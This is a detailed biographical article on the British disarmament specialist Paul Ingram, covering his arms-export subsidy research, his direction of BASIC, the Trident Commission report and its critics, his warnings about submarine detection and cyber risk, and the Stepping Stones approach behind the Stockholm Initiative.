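# Paul Ingram: a career in nuclear disarmament, from BASIC to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

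## Education, Green politics and arms-trade research, to 2007

Paul Ingram is a British specialist in nuclear weapons policy. From 2007 to 2019 he led the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank on nuclear disarmament. He later became academic programme manager at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies threats of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation might not recover. *Paul Ingram*, a profile from the conflict-resolution group Oxford Process, lists him as a research affiliate of CSER and the group's strategic analyst. Most public information about his early career comes from biographies that he or his employers wrote, and few outside sources confirm the details.

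### Deterrence, Trident and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ingram's subject is nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if an enemy believes the weapons would survive a first strike, so Britain keeps its own at sea. The British system, Trident, consists of submarines carrying US-built missiles with British warheads. The submarines wear out, so every few decades a government has to decide whether to build new ones, and much of the British argument about nuclear weapons is about that decision.

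The international debate about disarmament centres on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the US, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange they get access to civil nuclear technology and a commitment to pursue disarmament in good faith. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five are not honouring that commitment. Members meet at a Review Conference, normally every five years, to judge progress and try to agree further steps. Ingram (2021), in *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy*, called the outcome "an agreed but stalled programme of action".

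BASIC was founded in the 1980s and had offices in London and Washington. In 2007 it described itself as an "independent analysis and advocacy organisation" that examined nuclear policy, military strategy and armaments. By 2021 its description of itself put more emphasis on bringing governments and experts into dialogue, a change that took place while Ingram led the organisation.

### Campaigner, teacher and councillor

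In an interview, CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2022), Ingram said that he began as a teenage anti-nuclear campaigner in the early 1980s, when he felt the threat of nuclear war "viscerally". He went on to study Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Oxford and then International Relations at Warwick. At Oxford he used Green election campaigns to get students thinking about what he called the big issues, and in 1988 he became the first Green vice-president of the university's student union. (Some online profiles put this in 1998. That must be a slip, since by then he had been a city councillor for two years.)

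From 1991 to 1998 Ingram taught systems approaches at the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university. Systems thinking starts from the idea that the behaviour of a whole often comes from how its parts interact, so studying each part alone can't explain it. In an arms race, for example, each state builds weapons because its rival has them, each sees its own weapons as defensive, and both end up less safe than they intended. A systems thinker studies this loop instead of looking for one state to blame, considers how it appears from each side, and tries changing part of it to see what happens. Ingram told CSER that this teaching gave him a lasting interest in how global threats interact. He said people tend to treat climate change, pandemics and wars as rivals for attention, when the harder problem is managing their effects on each other.

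In the same decade, Ingram also took part in demonstrations and non-violent direct action against British and American nuclear deployments. He later wrote of that period that "it did not even matter to me whether it was effective". He is a Quaker, and he wanted to bear public witness so that the people responsible for the weapons would know that somebody opposed them on principle. Looking back, he thought his conviction had also limited his ability to influence others. He published this account in 2021, in the prologue to a guide to a much less confrontational kind of diplomacy. It is unusually frank for a campaigner, though his younger self is there partly as a contrast to the guide's approach.

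In 1996 voters in Central Ward, which covers most of the university, elected Ingram to Oxford City Council as a Green. He served until 2002, and for the last two years he co-led the council in a joint administration with the Liberal Democrats. He has described this as the Greens' first taste of political power in Britain.

### *The Subsidy Trap*

Ingram was also a researcher at Oxford Research Group, a small think tank on peace and security, where his best-known work was on conventional arms. In *The Subsidy Trap*, which the group published with the charity Saferworld in July 2001, he and Saferworld's Ian Davis disputed British governments' long-standing claim that arms exports were good for jobs and the economy. Opponents of the exports had until then relied mostly on moral arguments. Ingram and Davis estimated that the exports cost the British taxpayer £420 million a year, or roughly £4,600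 for each of the about 90,000 jobs that depended on them.

Oxford Research Group's press release, which trailfinder (2001) reposted on a pilots' forum as *New Report Unveils £420million Government Subsidy To Arms Exports*, gave four components:

- £227 million in export credit guarantees, a form of state insurance against foreign customers failing to pay
- £68 million in marketing and other help from government agencies, among them the Defence Export Services Organisation (DESO), the Ministry of Defence's arms sales office
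- £64 million in tax breaks on bribes and other corrupt practices
- £60 million for distortion of the ministry's own purchasing and other priorities

Ingram and Davis excluded from this total a further £570 million a year of public spending on weapons development, which they counted as an indirect subsidy to exports. They also estimated support for the defence industry as a whole at £4.25 billion, or £12,300 a job. Coyle (2001) reported this much larger figure in the *Independent* the next day, in *It's time to review arms industry's £4bn subsidy*. Coyle, an economist, was sympathetic but saw two decent arguments on the other side: Britain might not want to rely on France and the US for its weapons, and public money for research can bring unpredictable benefits.

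More than half of the £420 million came from the export credits, so the estimate largely depends on them. The Export Credits Guarantee Department (ECGD) insured exporters at rates below those of the private market, and Ingram explained in Peace News (2003) that the subsidy was the gap between the two. To estimate the market rate, he and Davis assumed that a typical arms customer was an emerging economy whose government debt carried a risk premium of 5%. They added 1% for risks specific to arms contracts, such as a buyer withholding payment over late or faulty equipment. Perlo-Freeman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes these assumptions in *Special Treatment* (2016), a review of British support for the arms trade.

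Figures that MPs quoted in a July 2002 debate, in Hansard (2002), allow a rough check. Harry Cohen put the military guarantees still at risk at £4.1 billion. Six per cent of that is £246 million a year. Paul Stinchcombe said exporters had paid £213 million in premiums over the 1990s, or about £21 million a year, and taking that off leaves £225 million, almost exactly the report's figure. But the result moves a lot with the assumed premium. When Ingram and Roy Isbister of Saferworld returned to the subject in *Escaping the Subsidy Trap* (2004), they lowered the 5% to 3.5%, which in the same rough sum would bring the answer down to about £163 million. (Their total for direct subsidy nonetheless came out slightly higher than before, at £453 million.)

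Ministers denied any subsidy. In the 2002 debate the trade minister Nigel Griffiths said that no defence business insured since Labour took office in May 1997 had led to a claim, and that the ECGD as a whole had paid £205 million into the Exchequer in 2000–01. Stinchcombe had already pointed out that over the 1990s the department paid £667 million in claims on arms deals, more than three times what it took in premiums. That is a cash loss of about £45 million a year, a fifth of what Ingram and Davis had calculated.

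The gap arises because cash accounts count only the defaults that happened, while Ingram and Davis priced the risk that the taxpayer carried whether or not anyone defaulted, just as fire insurance is worth something in a year without fires. Their method is better in principle, and the Liberal Democrat MP Vincent Cable, an economist, called an Oxford study with a nearly identical figure "methodologically faultless". That seems generous for a calculation that relied on one assumed average for all customers. Perlo-Freeman, who could see from later accounts which countries had bought what, used 0.78% for Oman, the largest recent customer, and 2.6% for the rest, plus the same 1% for contract risk.

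A more damaging objection was that the £420 million figure included four kinds of cost but no savings. Exports may save the government money, because a longer production run spreads a weapon's fixed costs and makes each unit cheaper for the British forces. The Conservative MP Robert Key told the same debate that the Ministry of Defence put this saving at £350 million to £400 million a year, which would cancel most of the subsidy. Ingram accepted in Peace News that there was "some truth" in the argument but thought the benefits overstated. He added that the ministry could end up buying the wrong equipment in order to win foreign orders, citing the RAF's purchase of Hawk aircraft, which he considered outdated.

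An official study of the economics of UK arms exports appeared in December 2001. According to the Campaign Against Arms Trade's press release *New UK Arms Export Report* (2001), the Commons Defence Committee had asked for the study, and two Ministry of Defence economists wrote it with two academics. In the journal version, *The economic costs and benefits of UK defence exports*, Chalmers, Davies and colleagues (2002) estimated the effects of halving Britain's arms exports. The government would be worse off by £40 million to £100 million a year, at most 0.4% of the defence budget, with a one-off adjustment cost of £0.9 billion to £1.4 billion spread over five years. They judged these effects small and concluded that the case for or against arms exports should rest mainly on non-economic grounds.

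Both sides cited this study in their favour. Two weeks after *The Subsidy Trap* came out, the defence minister Lewis Moonie told MPs that he did not expect the economists to find a subsidy (Hansard 2001). He later said they had found a "significant net benefit" from exports (Hansard 2002). Ingram's article in Peace News quoted the conclusion that the costs of cutting exports were small and largely one-off, and said it looked as if campaigners had "the government on the run". He left out the finding that the Treasury would lose money every year. The study went against him on whether exports were a net drain on public funds, but supported him rather well on the broader question of whether the economy needed them.

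Perlo-Freeman traces the disagreement to method: the official study used low estimates for some subsidies, excluded all research spending, and assumed larger savings from long production runs than other authors did. Stephen Martin's *The subsidy savings from reducing UK arms exports* (1999) had earlier put the figure at just under £2,000 a job, less than half of Ingram and Davis's figure. Mayhew (2004), in *A Dead Giveaway*, a doctoral thesis on the arms industry's links with government, estimated the annual net cost at between £228 million and a possible £990 million. The upper figure equals Ingram and Davis's £420 million plus their £570 million for research. It seems that the state did subsidise arms exports, mainly through export credits, and that £420 million was a defensible but high estimate of the support before deducting any savings.

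### Senior analyst at BASIC

Ingram then moved to BASIC as a senior analyst. His 2021 biography dates this to 2001, but in 2007 BASIC said he had held the post for five years, which points to 2002. The later date fits better, since BASIC co-published the 2004 sequel to *The Subsidy Trap* but not the original. His work covered defence economics, arms export promotion, the replacement of the Trident submarines and Iran's nuclear programme.

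He kept up his activism alongside the job. As the Green Party's defence spokesperson, he sat on the steering group of the Stop the War Coalition, the alliance behind the British protests against the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and commented on the war on television. He also helped the campaigner Guy Hughes set up Crisis Action, a network of organisations that campaign together to protect civilians in wars. Ingram was its first chair, from 2004 to 2007, and told CSER that he managed the organisation through the transition after Hughes died in 2006.

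When BASIC promoted Ingram in 2007, it credited him with "a number of successes", including the government's decision to close DESO. *The Subsidy Trap* had recommended the closure six years earlier. Gordon Brown announced it in July 2007, within a month of becoming prime minister, and moved the work of promoting arms exports to UK Trade and Investment, the agency that promoted civilian exports. The official reason, which MPs quoted in the *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Eighth Report* (2008), was "much greater institutional alignment across Government".

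Other accounts point to money. Before the decision, the defence news site Battle Updates reported that the Treasury's spending review was considering whether DESO should exist, a look that its head, Alan Garwood, described as "root-and-branch". Saferworld, Ingram's old publishing partner, noted the "apparent prominence of the Treasury" in the decision, and also that BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, was then facing bribery allegations that extended to DESO. A CAAT campaigner in Peace News credited years of campaigning and the economic case that CAAT and other groups had pressed in 2006–07, writing that Brown "realised that he could save money". The article does not mention BASIC. Ingram had helped to build that economic case, so an indirect influence is plausible, but none of these accounts names him as a cause.

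Campaigners also disagreed about how much they had won. CAAT's *Memorandum from Campaign Against Arms Trade*, written for a parliamentary committee in December 2007, welcomed the end of the industry's special place inside the Ministry of Defence but noted that the successor unit would start with 240 staff. Saferworld complained that, after heavy industry lobbying, there would in effect be no cut in staff or resources. Costs seem to have fallen later. DESO had cost about £15 million a year, and Perlo-Freeman gives its successor's net operating cost as £3 million in 2013–14, though their duties were not identical.

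BASIC's other claim about the arms trade, "reduced support" for the ECGD, is harder to match to events. If it meant less insurance for arms deals, theopposite was happening at the time. According to Perlo-Freeman, arms rose from 42% of the department's new business in 2006/07 to 57% in 2007/08. In July 2007 Saferworld (2007) still put the export credit subsidy to the defence sector at over £200 million a year. The arms share fell to 1% only in 2008/09, after BASIC had made its claim and BAE had cancelled the insurance on its Saudi sales. Perlo-Freeman suggests that BAE may have done so because the ECGD was under pressure to check such deals more carefully for corruption. A sale of Typhoon fighters to Oman pushed the share back up to 47% in 2012/13.

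BASIC said only that Ingram's work had contributed to the debate, in Parliament and elsewhere, about delaying the new Trident submarines. The Commons had voted in March 2007 to go ahead with them. Ingram took over BASIC's London office later that year from Ian Davis, his co-author on *The Subsidy Trap*.

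## Leading BASIC and the Trident Commission, 2007-2019

Ingram became BASIC's co-executive director in London in November 2007 and its sole director in April 2008. By then he also had a television programme in Tehran. Earlier in 2007 four American elder statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world without nuclear weapons, and BASIC said it would use its network to strengthen that call. Ingram promised "new and imaginative ways" of raising the subject's profile in London.

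### A talk show on Iranian state television

In autumn 2007 Iran's domestic state news channel asked Ingram to host a weekly hour-long talk show at peak time, which he did until 2012. Each episode had a couple of guests and, by his own estimate, a million viewers, most of them sympathetic to their government. In *Confessions of a Weapon*, an essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, he wrote that he had no script and was free to criticise Iranian policy. But during the Arab uprisings of 2011 the channel briefed him each week to draw out the official message that Iran's Islamic Revolution was at last spreading to the Sunni world. Ingram says a different account emerged on the programme, and that even his guests from the Muslim Brotherhood admitted they had not led the protests.

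The show seems to have attracted little published criticism. Lieberman (2011), in *Tehran Times Interview*, mildly mocked it and Ingram's attendance at a disarmament conference in Tehran that June, but thought Ingram had gained an insight into Iranian politics that most Americans lacked. Human rights groups have criticised the broadcaster far more harshly. FIDH and Justice for Iran's *Orwellian State* describes forty years of forced confessions and defamatory programmes on Iranian state media. A foreign expert who could disagree on air was useful to such a broadcaster, whatever he said. The title of Ingram's essay hints that he knew this, though he doesn't discuss the confessions.

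Ingram's biography at Oxford Process credits him with "helping facilitate back-channel negotiations that contributed to the nuclear deal", the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. His essay gives a more modest account of one meeting, during a visit to Tehran, with Esfandiar Rahim Mashaei, chief of staff to President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. They discussed cultural exchange, technical conferences and back-channel talks between Iran and Britain.

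The secret talks behind the deal were between Iran and the United States. Richard Nephew, a former US negotiator, says in The National's *The art of the Iran deal* (2026) that they grew out of messages passed through Oman in 2011–12, and NPR (2015) reported on the face-to-face meetings that the American diplomat William Burns led in 2013. Ingram places his visit a year or two before the Oman talks. He may have helped officials in Tehran to consider such contacts possible, but this lacks outside confirmation, and the known channel involved other people. The meeting had consequences for Ingram. Iranian courts later convicted Mashaei of crimes against national security, and Ingram says reports of the case described him as a British spy. He calls the accusation baseless and doubts he can return to Iran.

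### Why BASIC convened the Trident Commission

In the same years Ingram taught systems thinking to senior civil servants at the National School of Government. He told them that change works better when people with many different perspectives take part in the decision. In *What is BASIC thinking?* (2014), he recalls that one student, aware of his past as a Green politician and peace activist, asked how he applied this in his own life. Ingram had to admit that he fell short, and decided to find new ways of working.

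The Trident Commission was the main result. The government was due to decide in 2016 whether to replace its four Vanguard-class submarines, and Ingram thought the debate had become a ritual between fixed camps. In *Moving to nuclear zero* (2013), he wrote that arguments putting global security ahead of British capabilities would not win enough support in Britain. He therefore wanted members of the British establishment to examine the question starting from national security. In BASIC's *Beyond the Trident Commission Report*, he said the hope was that they would discard the weak arguments and leave a clearer core to debate. He did not tell BASIC's supporters that these establishment figures would come to share its view.

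BASIC launched the Commission in Parliament on 9 February 2011. Its co-chairs came from the three main parties: Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, a former Conservative defence and foreign secretary, and Menzies Campbell, a former leader of the Liberal Democrats. BASIC's *The Trident Commission* lists the other five members:

- Alyson Bailes, a former head of security policy at the Foreign Office
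- Jeremy Greenstock, a former ambassador to the United Nations
- Lord Guthrie, a former chief of the defence staff
- Peter Hennessy, a historian of British government
- Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who was also a founder of CSER

None of the commissioners took a fee. The Commission's funding came from charitable trusts, mainly Quaker or peace-minded ones such as the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the Polden Puckham Charitable Foundation. *Deterrence, Disarmament, Non-Proliferation and UK Trident* (Simpson, 2013), a briefing for the Commission, also lists the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation that supports disarmament, in its acknowledgements. Several of the commissioners had run the nuclear policy that these funders opposed.

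### The report of 1 July 2014

After three years the eight commissioners unanimously recommended that Britain keep its nuclear weapons, and keep them on Trident submarines. They saw no advantage in cheaper-sounding alternatives such as cruise missiles. BASIC's staff helped draft the 43-page text, but the conclusions were those of the commissioners, who had worked without classified briefings.

The commissioners accepted only some of the arguments for keeping Trident. Tony Blair's government had defended it in 2006 as a general insurance policy against an uncertain future. Ingram explained that the commissioners rejected this argument because nuclear weapons are irrelevant to nearly every emerging threat and because any state could use it to justify acquiring them. They also rejected the claim that Britain needed the weapons for its standing in the world. Naval Technology quoted their advice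 that British representatives should "downplay any linkage" between the two, except that having weapons would keep Britain in disarmament talks among the nuclear-weapon states. The commissioners did not consider jobs a key reason to keep Trident either, since other spending could support the economy just as well.

BASIC's chair set out the three remaining dangers in *Building Dialogue*. Russia or another heavily armed nuclear state might turn aggressive, a smaller or newly nuclear state might acquire the reach to threaten Britain, or somebody might develop biological or other weapons with comparable effects. The commissioners disagreed about how likely each was, but agreed that Britain should keep the weapons if there was "more than a negligible chance" that they would play a decisive part in its defence or that of its allies. They also doubted that the United States would protect Europe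 indefinitely, and Jenkins notes their concern that Washington might resent a British withdrawal, because the two countries' Trident programmes share costs and expertise.

Their recommendations for reducing the role of the weapons received much less press attention:

- **Warheads.** The government should study further cuts. According to Ritchie (2014), in *Response to the Trident Commission Report*, this included revisiting the "Moscow criterion", the old requirement that the British force be able to destroy the Russian capital, which largely determines its size.
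- **Continuous patrols.** Since 1968 Britain has always had at least one armed submarine at sea. The commissioners split over whether it still needed to, and proposed talks with the United States and France about coordinating patrols.
- **First use.** Britain should raise with the other nuclear-weapon states a joint promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It should also move towards saying that their sole purpose is to deter nuclear attack.
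- **Timing.** The government should publish a technical assessment of whether it could safely put off the 2016 decision.

Rifkind and Browne, two of the chairs, disagreed over continuous patrols. Grossman (2014), in *The U.K. Is Fine With Its Fleet of Nuclear Subs*, quoted Rifkind as saying that without them there would be long periods with "no effective deterrent in the event of a sudden emergency". Browne questioned whether round-the-clock patrols made sense "in the absence of any threat", given that American and French submarines were also at sea.

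The proposal on first use is in tension with the list of dangers. If the weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack, they can't also deter a biological one. The commissioners may have meant to make an exception for future weapons of a scale that nobody yet has, but then "sole purpose" would be an odd name for the policy.

### The critics and Ingram's reply

Anti-nuclear campaigners were dismayed. Before publication, some told the *Independent* that the report was "bizarre" and that BASIC should shelve it quietly, and they were angry that it apparently failed to ask what else the money could buy (Leftly 2014, *Keeping Trident 'stops nuclear blackmail,' claims cross-party commission*). The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which had submitted evidence to the inquiry, published what BASIC itself called an almost point-by-point rebuttal. CND's general secretary, Kate Hudson, thought the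 findings showed how ingrained pro-Trident thinking was at Westminster. Lowry, who attended the launch, described the panel in *A Basic Error on Trident* (2014) as "the Establishment in aspic". Lowry pointed out to the commissioners that, despite their commitment to multilateral disarmament, the only examples they could give were weapons that states had scrapped unilaterally because they were old.

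In *Comments on the Trident Commission*, written for the health professionals' charity Medact, Frank Boulton was somewhat encouraged that senior figures were willing to discuss "threshold status", in which Britain would keep the ability to build nuclear weapons without having any. But he objected that the commissioners said almost nothing about what a nuclear war would do, including the slow starvation of millions or even billions of people who had no part in it. He also thought their proposal to reduce stocks of bomb material was almost meaningless, because it covered only the military stock when Britain also held more than 100 tonnes of civil plutonium.

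The most searching response came from Nick Ritchie of the University of York. Ritchie and Ingram had already argued together, in *A Progressive Nuclear Policy*, for rethinking continuous patrols. Ritchie welcomed the recommendations and had not expected the commissioners to give up Trident, but complained that they had used a strategic argument to hide a political judgement about what was possible in Britain.

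On Ritchie's reading, they had reintroduced the insurance argument. They accepted that Britain faced no threat to its survival and had faced none for about 25 years, so their case depended entirely on a possible future danger. No government could ever rule that out, which makes the argument permanent. By the same logic, if Britain needs its own weapons because American protection might lapse, so do Japan, South Korea, Germany and Turkey. Yet most countries that could build nuclear weapons don't conclude that they need them. Ritchie suggested that Britain does because it sees itself as a power with a duty to intervene abroad, and intervening is how it would most likely come to face such a threat.

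This seems largely right. The commissioners did narrow the argument by counting only dangers from an identifiable enemy that can be deterred, which rules out Trident as an answer to terrorism or state collapse. But because the threshold is only "more than negligible", the narrower argument still supports the same submarines.

Ingram agreed with some of this criticism and called the report "flawed". He wrote that BASIC believed British nuclear weapons contributed nothing significant to European security and that giving them up, with enough diplomatic skill, could transform the disarmament talks. In Peace News, he defended BASIC to readers who wondered whether it had gone over to the "dark side". Drawing on *Immunity to Change*, by the Harvard psychologists Robert Kegan and Lisa Lahey, he argued that people resist change because of hidden commitments to what they already do. He said that lecturing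 or heckling people tends to entrench those commitments, and that it works better to help them find the contradictions within their own beliefs.

He said the commissioners were "exactly the sort of people" who would have to change their minds before Britain disarmed. If BASIC had talked them into unilateral disarmament, he argued, their former colleagues would have dismissed them as naive. Instead they had honestly set out "a rather weak case" for a very large investment, and people could now question it on its own terms, asking whether Britain would really face such a threat alone and whether anyone would believe that it would use the weapons.

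### What happened to the argument after 2014

BASIC's chair wrote that the commissioners' views had clearly shifted, but an outsider can't check this without a record of where each of them began. Browne is the most likely to have changed his mind. He was defence secretary when the Commons voted in 2007 to replace the submarines, and by 2014 he doubted the need for continuous patrols. But he had taken up disarmament diplomacy by 2008, well before the Commission existed. Rifkind held to his position on patrols, and published a paper alongside the report arguing that cancelling Trident could cost more in the short term than keeping it.

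Outside the commission, the report's conclusion had more influence than its reasoning. The day after the launch, Progressive Britain's *Only a pro-Trident policy holds water* (2014) presented it to Labour readers as support for renewal that was more telling because unilateralists had paid for it. BASIC's choice of members and funders had made the report hard to dismiss, which helped Trident's supporters. Politicians also continued to use arguments that the commissioners had rejected. On 14 July, less than two weeks after publication, the defence secretary Philip Hammond repeated the status argument almost word for word when he agreed in the Commons that surrendering the deterrent would weaken Britain's position on the UN Security Council.

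The government went ahead with the decision, and on 18 July 2016 the Commons voted by a large majority to build four new Dreadnought-class submarines, which are meant to serve into the 2060s. In 2021 the government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, having previously planned to reduce it to 180, and stopped publishing some figures. A witness, in evidence published by UK Parliament, guessed that the reasons were as much practical as a show of resolve, but expected trouble at the next NPT Review Conference. Labour's return to power in 2024 brought no change. Brixey-Williams (2024), in *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?*, quotes Labour's commitment to nuclear deterrence as "unshakeable" and "absolute".

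The government did the opposite of what the Commission advised on warheads and ignored its advice on timing. Little of this can be blamed on Ingram's method. Russia had annexed Crimea four months before the report appeared, which made the first of the three dangers look much less hypothetical, and CND's more direct opposition didn't stop the submarines either. But there is little sign that the Commission influenced people close to power, which was how Ingram had justified it.

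### Could an enemy find or hack the submarines?

From about 2016 Ingram put more weight on a technical argument. As he had advised in Peace News, he started from something supporters of Trident already believe, that an enemy can't find the submarines, and asked how long that would remain true.

Submarines are safe because the ocean is large and expensive to search. Cheap underwater drones and sensor networks could change this, since a navy can build them in large numbers, accept losses and upgrade them every few years. A submarine takes decades to design and build, and much of its design is then fixed. Britain is especially exposed because it often has only one armed submarine at sea, so an enemy who could follow it could threaten the whole force on patrol. BASIC published a study of the problem by the technology writer David Hambling five days before the 2016 vote. Ministers were not persuaded.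 Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Could Trident be hacked?* cites then defence secretary Michael Fallon's assurance that, according to classified analysis, Trident would not become obsolete.

The other half of the case was the risk of cyberattack. In *Hacking UK Trident*, Ingram and Stanislav Abaimov, a doctoral researcher in cybersecurity in Rome, challenged the view that the submarines are safe because their systems have no connection to the internet (Abaimov and Ingram, 2017). They accepted that this isolation makes it very difficult for an outsider to break in during a patrol. But a submarine depends on software and components from many suppliers, and on people to build, update and repair them, so somebody could tamper with a system long before the vessel sails. Such an attack would need sustained effort and good intelligence, so Abaimov and Ingram saw other states as the main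 danger and explicitly set aside the idea of a teenage hacker starting a nuclear war. They concluded that the navy could reduce the risk but not remove it, and called for cyber protection to have the highest priority throughout the building of the Dreadnoughts.

In BASIC's *UK's Trident nuclear submarines 'vulnerable to catastrophic hack'* (2017), Browne supported the warning, calling it "irresponsibly complacent" to imagine that nuclear systems are immune. The Ministry of Defence had said a year earlier that it continually assessed the system's security, including against cyber threats. Abaimov and Ingram used only public sources and said their conclusions could not be final. They make a good case that the weakness exists, but nobody without access to the navy's defences can say how serious it is.

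They believed that doubt alone could do harm. A government that suspects an enemy has found its submarine or corrupted its systems may feel in a crisis that it has to fire before it loses the chance.

Ingram (2025) returned to this danger in an UnHerd article on 27 June, days after the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced the purchase of 12 F-35A fighters that can carry American nuclear bombs. The purchase puzzled Ingram because the United States would control the bombs, and because the ministry had rejected aircraft as an alternative to Trident in 2013 on the grounds that an enemy could destroy them too easily. He wondered whether officials were losing confidence in Trident and had begun to pay for "a limited and unsatisfactory plan B". He cited official auditors' warnings of severe problems with the new submarines' reactors, and a defence review's call for the government to define the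 Dreadnoughts' successor within the current Parliament, some 30 years before the Dreadnoughts are due to retire. He thought the Dreadnoughts could be redundant before their first patrol, then about seven years away.

The plan B theory is speculation, and Ingram put it as a question. He also offered simpler explanations, such as flattering Donald Trump and pleasing the RAF, and conceded that the government was very unlikely to abandon the submarines with about £25 billion already spent. Trident's vulnerability is also a difficult argument for a disarmer to use, because someone who accepts it can conclude that Britain should spend more on protecting Trident or buy a different nuclear weapon. If Ingram was right about the F-35A, the government was starting to do the latter.

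### The Middle East Treaty Organisation and departure from BASIC

BASIC also worked on the Middle East under Ingram, partly with Foreign Office money. In 2017 he helped the Israeli disarmament campaigner Sharon Dolev and the policy analyst Emad Kiyaei set up the Middle East Treaty Organisation (METO), a civil society group that promotes a regional zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. NPT members have endorsed such a zone since 1995 but have not established it. Israel, which has nuclear weapons but has never acknowledged them, has not joined the NPT and wants regional peace first. Arab states and Iran, however, see its arsenal as the problem to solve. Ingram ran expert workshops across the region, and The Cairo Review describes him as a core member of the project.

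He stepped down as BASIC's director in July 2019, after nearly twelve years, and stayed on as a senior fellow. By then he was working with Swedish diplomats on a way to restart disarmament talks among the NPT's members.

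## The Stepping Stones Approach and the Stockholm Initiative, from 2018

The NPT's members had agreed on what to do about disarmament long before Ingram began working with Swedish diplomats. The 2000 Review Conference produced 13 steps, and the 2010 conference produced a 64-point action plan. They included bringing the 1996 ban on nuclear tests into force, negotiating an end to the production of bomb material, and reducing the role of nuclear weapons in military doctrine. Very little of this had happened by 2018. The test ban was still not in force, the UN's Conference on Disarmament had been deadlocked for about two decades, and the 2015 Review Conference had ended without agreement.

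Many states without nuclear weapons concluded that the five nuclear-weapon states had never meant to carry out the disarmament plans. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons for states that join. No nuclear-armed state has joined. The US State Department argued that the security environment had to improve before disarmament could proceed.

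In *Stepping Stones to Disarmament* (2019), Ingram and Maxwell Downman, an analyst at BASIC, gave a different explanation for the failure. They argued that each agreed step required too much at once. Governments feared that even opening negotiations would create pressure they could not control. The diplomats who discussed disarmament also had little contact with the military planners and politicians who decided nuclear policy.

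### From security assurances to stepping stones

The Stepping Stones approach grew out of the narrower problem of negative security assurances, which are promises by nuclear-armed states not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against states that have none. All five nuclear-weapon states have given one, but only China's is unconditional. The other four make various exceptions, such as for states they judge to be breaking the NPT, for allies of another nuclear-weapon state, or for attacks with chemical or biological weapons.

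Between 2016 and 2018 the German foreign ministry held a series of diplomatic side events on these assurances and invited Ingram to speak. He proposed that the nuclear-weapon states tighten their exceptions and eventually give them up, without waiting for a global treaty. He came to think the same idea would suit other parts of the disarmament agenda if each agreed step were divided into "steps-within-steps" that governments could take immediately.

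In early 2018 the Swedish disarmament team invited Ingram to Stockholm to discuss the Middle East zone and the state of disarmament diplomacy, and they decided to develop the idea together. His main partner was Andrés Jato, who headed disarmament and non-proliferation at the foreign ministry.

This account comes from Ingram and BASIC, but the documents support it. Sweden's *Unlocking disarmament diplomacy through a “stepping stone” approach* (2019), a working paper for NPT members, has the same four aims as the BASIC report of the same month: reducing the role of nuclear weapons, rebuilding habits of cooperation, reducing nuclear risks, and increasing transparency. The Swedish paper does not mention BASIC. Ingram and Downman wrote that Swedish views had strongly influenced their own, so it is hard to tell which ideas came from whom.

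Ingram also founded an organisation called Emergent Change in 2019 to promote the method, which he named the Stepping Stones Approach.

### How the method works

Ingram and Downman gave a stepping stone five properties:

- It moves towards disarmament, by building trust or capacity, or by reducing nuclear risk or the role of the weapons.
- It does not significantly weaken a state against a strategic competitor.
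- It does not depend on international relations improving first.
- Its value lies as much in signalling a willingness to go further as in its direct effect.
- It can take any form: one state or several, with or without a formal agreement.

Ingram and Downman objected that when a nuclear-weapon state withholds its assurance from any country it judges to be breaking the NPT, it implies using nuclear threats to enforce a treaty. They suggested that only states with an illicit nuclear arsenal should lose the assurance. This change would bring the assurance closer to the unconditional one that states without nuclear weapons have sought for decades. It would not weaken a government's position against nuclear-armed rivals, which the assurance does not cover. A government could make the change by publishing a single statement, even during a crisis with Russia or China, and would show other states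 that it saw fewer uses for its weapons.

Ingram's December 2021 report describes a cycle of five steps for states to follow. The first is a vision, in this case of a world in which no state without nuclear weapons faces a nuclear threat. He wanted states to treat such visions as a direction that they might later revise.

The second step is to analyse the situation and accept it as it is, which means finding out why defence planners want the exception. Ingram borrowed the idea of a "polarity", a tension that people can manage but not solve. Ambiguity about when a government would use nuclear weapons complicates an aggressor's plans, while clarity reduces the risk of war through misunderstanding. Both have drawbacks, and a planner who hears a critic admit this may be more willing to discuss them. The Trident Commission had also started from the concerns of people who supported the weapons.

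In the third step, states without nuclear weapons propose the narrower wording and invite the planners to improve it. In the fourth, the government adopts a new assurance. The fifth is to review the result and decide what to address next, perhaps the exception for chemical and biological weapons.

US policy on that exception shows how easily a government can reverse such a change. The 2010 nuclear posture review said that conventional forces could deter a chemical or biological attack, and the 2018 review said the opposite.

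Two of the properties are also in tension. If a government loses nothing by taking a step, other states have little reason to take it as a sign of good intentions. Planners will most readily give up the exceptions they never expected to use. Giving up the ones they value would be more convincing but would feel like a sacrifice. Ingram and Downman's partial answer was that defence ministries probably underestimate how much their exceptions offend other countries. If so, some concessions matter far more to the states that receive them than to the state that makes them, and the method seems most promising in those cases.

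### The sixteen states and their 22 proposals

Ingram and his colleagues presented the method at an NPT meeting in New York in spring 2019. The next day Margot Wallström, the Swedish foreign minister, introduced Sweden's paper. She warned that members "cannot come empty-handed" to the next Review Conference, then due in 2020.

On 11 June Sweden hosted ministers and senior officials from sixteen states without nuclear weapons. This group became the Stockholm Initiative. According to *Officials Urge Disarmament ‘Stepping Stones’* (Taheran, 2019), seven of the states were under American nuclear protection: Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and Spain. The other nine were Argentina, Ethiopia, Finland, Indonesia, Jordan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. Some of the sixteen had joined the TPNW. Ingram considered the group's formation a major achievement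 because, he wrote, no such group of foreign ministers had met regularly on nuclear disarmament for a generation.

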